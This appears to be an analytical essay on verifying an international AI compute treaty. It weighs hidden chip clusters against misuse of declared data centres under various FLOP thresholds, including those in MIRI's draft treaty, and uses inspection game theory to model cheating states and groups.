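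A study cited in the paper found that developers used fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. At present, a covert project would also need skilled researchers, who might reveal it. If AI systems learn to do most of the research, the project would need only chips and a capable model, and whistleblowers would be much less useful.

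### How long a prohibited run would take

The importance of hidden chips depends on how long they would take to cross the threshold. The table assumes 40% utilisation and uses two illustrative thresholds.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

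Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is little threat by itself, because the chips would probably wear out before completing a prohibited run, but under a limit of 10^24, the same cluster could complete one every month. The lower limit also leaves little time to respond to misuse. An operator with 100,000 declared chips could finish a prohibited run within hours, so inspectors who visited once a month would arrive too late to stop it.

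#### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty sets three limits:

- It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It prohibits further training of models that existed before the treaty if that training exceeds 10^23 FLOP.
- It requires advance approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

Clusters no larger than 16 H100s can stay outside declared facilities. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The table gives five years for 10^24 because MIRI's computing rate is 2.5 times as high. MIRI assumes 8-bit numbers, which double the peak rate, and 50% utilisation instead of the table's 40%.

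On MIRI's assumptions, someone could lawfully keep an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s and use it to exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models after about 73 days. With 100 hidden H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about four months. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that many chips fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

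The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips and a 10^26 FLOP training run much more easily than 1,000 chips and a 10^24 FLOP run, and that they probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. MIRI gave these enforcement problems little weight because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and it preferred to set the limit too low rather than too high. That is a reasonable choice if the danger could begin near 10^24 FLOP, but a low limit makes hidden sites much more important.

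#### Do low thresholds weaken only the search for hidden sites?

Koopmanschap and Barten are only partly right to think that checks on declared chips would hold up better as thresholds fall. Their reason is that inspectors monitor each chip individually. The next table compares a hidden site that takes a year to reach each threshold with a declared data center of 100,000 H100s that does the same run, again at 40% utilisation.

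| Training threshold | H100s needed at a hidden site | Power for the hidden site | Share of the declared data center's chip-hours for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.1 megawatts | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 1.1 megawatts | 0.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 11 megawatts | 8% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 111 megawatts | 79% |

Chip diversion and misuse of declared compute shrink at the same rate. Baker and colleagues warn that a small share of all AI compute could fall within a verifier's margin of error. Utilisation is so uncertain that 0.08% of a data center's chip-hours almost certainly would.

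Koopmanschap and Barten's argument still holds because, in addition to use accounting, they assume that inspectors have continuous access to the chips and that a complete shutdown is available as a last resort. Limits on the connections between chips would also help, because they don't depend on accounting for every hour of use. A low threshold makes both failures harder to detect, but a verifier can still prevent misuse if governments will accept the disruption these measures cause. If a government won't let inspectors interrupt its AI services, the verifier loses much of its ability to prevent misuse.

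### The weakest link

Suppose inspectors would detect 90% of hidden sites but only 30% of prohibited runs on declared chips. A cheater who knows these odds will use declared chips, so the treaty has only about a 30% chance of catching them. Spending more on satellites to detect 99% of hidden sites would not change that chance, but detecting 60% of prohibited runs on declared chips would double it.

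The verifier might achieve this without a larger budget. If raising the chance of detection by one percentage point costs the same for either kind of cheating, the verifier can move money from the search for hidden sites to checks on use until both chances are 60%. If each point costs twice as much for checks on use, both chances would be 50%, which is still much better than 30%.

Game theorists have reached similar results in other settings. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2023) analyses an inspector who places sensors of differing accuracy around a network. When the sensors cover separate areas, the inspector's best strategy makes detection equally likely in every area the attacker targets. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers a similarly cautious nuclear inspector,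 who plans for the arrangement that makes detection hardest so that the chance of detection holds whatever the host country does.

The real percentages for an AI treaty are unknown, so the argument doesn't show which side is weaker, but it does give a reason to look at where effort is going. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight existing proposals focus more on monitored chips than on keeping new chips under control or finding hidden ones. If hidden sites are the weaker side, that balance is wrong. But they caution that progress on detection may be hard, so researchers shouldn't necessarily concentrate on it.

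#### When the easier breach costs more

A cheater cares about costs as well as detection. Suppose a successful run is worth 100 to a state and getting caught costs it 50. Inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting misuse and a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site. The expected gains are:

misuse: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55

hidden site: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25

Now suppose misuse would interrupt services worth 40, while the state set aside chips years ago and can run them at a cost of 5. Misuse is then worth 15 and the hidden site is worth 20, so the state chooses the hidden site even though inspectors are more likely to find it.

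If the verifier raises its chance of finding hidden sites to 60%, the hidden site is worth only 5 to the state, so the state switches to misuse. The chance of catching the state falls from 50% to 30%, but the treaty deters cheating slightly better because the state's best expected gain drops from 20 to 15. The verifier should therefore try to reduce the cheater's best expected gain, which may not maximise the chance of detection.

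A private group that has no declared cluster and can't rent one can cheat only by using chips at a hidden site. Better searches for hidden sites therefore matter a great deal against such a group, even if they make no difference against a state with a million chips.

#### When someone misjudges the odds

The weakest-link argument assumes that the cheater knows the chances of detection. It might know them for misuse, because the operator can study the meters next to its chips and try small violations to see whether anyone notices. Learning what foreign intelligence agencies know about its hidden sites would be much harder. A cautious government might overestimate what those agencies can detect and leave its hidden chips switched off.

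The verifier can also be wrong, and that is more dangerous. It can test its checks on how declared compute is used by asking a friendly team to hide a training run in a declared data center. It could test its search for hidden sites by having an ally conceal a cluster, but an ally's site may be easier to find than one a hostile state has spent years preparing. If the chance of finding a hidden site is really 20% instead of the supposed 90%, that search is the weakest part of verification, and inspectors may have no evidence of their mistake.

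#### Small breaches that add up

A cheater can also use both methods at once. Suppose it divides a prohibited run in half, with one half on declared chips and the other at a hidden site. If inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting the first half and a 60% chance of detecting the other, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 68%.

That is far worse for the cheater than the 30% chance of detection it would face by doing everything on declared chips. But if each half is small enough to pass as measurement error and has a 5% chance of detection, the combined chance is only about 10%. Splitting the run helps the cheater when detection becomes much less likely as violations get smaller. In that case, the treaty offers even less protection than its weakest safeguard does against an unsplit run.

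Splitting a violation over time gives inspectors repeated chances to detect it. If they have an independent 5% chance each month, their chance over a year is 46%. But if the same faulty estimate of utilisation hides the work every month, their chance over the year may stay close to 5%. Inspectors should therefore vary their methods.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models a party that can violate an agreement several times, for example by diverting nuclear material in stages until it has enough for a bomb. In this model, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on whether an earlier violation went undetected, which is useful because an inspector normally wouldn't know.

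The verifier also has to decide how to respond to a series of suspicious but inconclusive findings. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could ask for an explanation, investigate the site more closely or, in extreme cases, demand that the operator turn off some of its clusters. Governments could also impose part of a penalty for each ambiguous finding, or impose the full penalty with some probability. Either approach would discourage a party from committing small violations that add up to a serious one, but would sometimes punish honest operators for faulty meters.

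### How the answer changes with the rule

Under an ownership cap, only hidden chips matter, so the verifier can spend its whole budget on the inventory and the search for undeclared clusters.

A high training threshold means that misuse matters more than diversion, at least for the largest operators. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives an example limit of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, which is about the peak rate of 100,000 H100s. To reach the training limit in a year, a hidden site would need about 79,000 H100s and 111 megawatts, which would be difficult to conceal. An operator with a single declared data center of 100,000 H100s would also struggle to hide the run, because it would take most of the center's capacity. But an operator with a million H100s could do it with about 8% of its chip-hours. A verifier that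 misjudged a utilisation of 40% by four percentage points could miss a run of that size. As companies build more data centers, a fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of their capacity, so misuse becomes easier to hide.

Under a low threshold such as MIRI's, hidden sites are probably the bigger problem. Inspectors at a declared data center can ask for more access, restrict the network or have the chips switched off. None of these measures affects 100 chips in an unknown container, which the verifier would have to find through sales records, informants and intelligence.

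A ban on a type of training may have to address both failures at different stages of one project. If a treaty prohibits new training methods, for example, researchers might experiment on a few hidden chips and do the large run on declared ones. Inspectors would be unlikely to find the experiments but much more likely to catch the large run. MIRI's draft treaty would allow only approved methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP. Developers would have to submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing. Inspectors would need to know more than whether chips were being used for training or inference, since the chips might be training a permitted model with permitted methods.

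*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones. Researchers therefore need more computing power to test whether a method works at scale, which pushes them towards declared clusters or a larger hidden site. If the test needs 10,000 chips, inspectors have a reasonable chance of detecting it in either place. If it needs only 100, they may depend on someone inside the project to report it.
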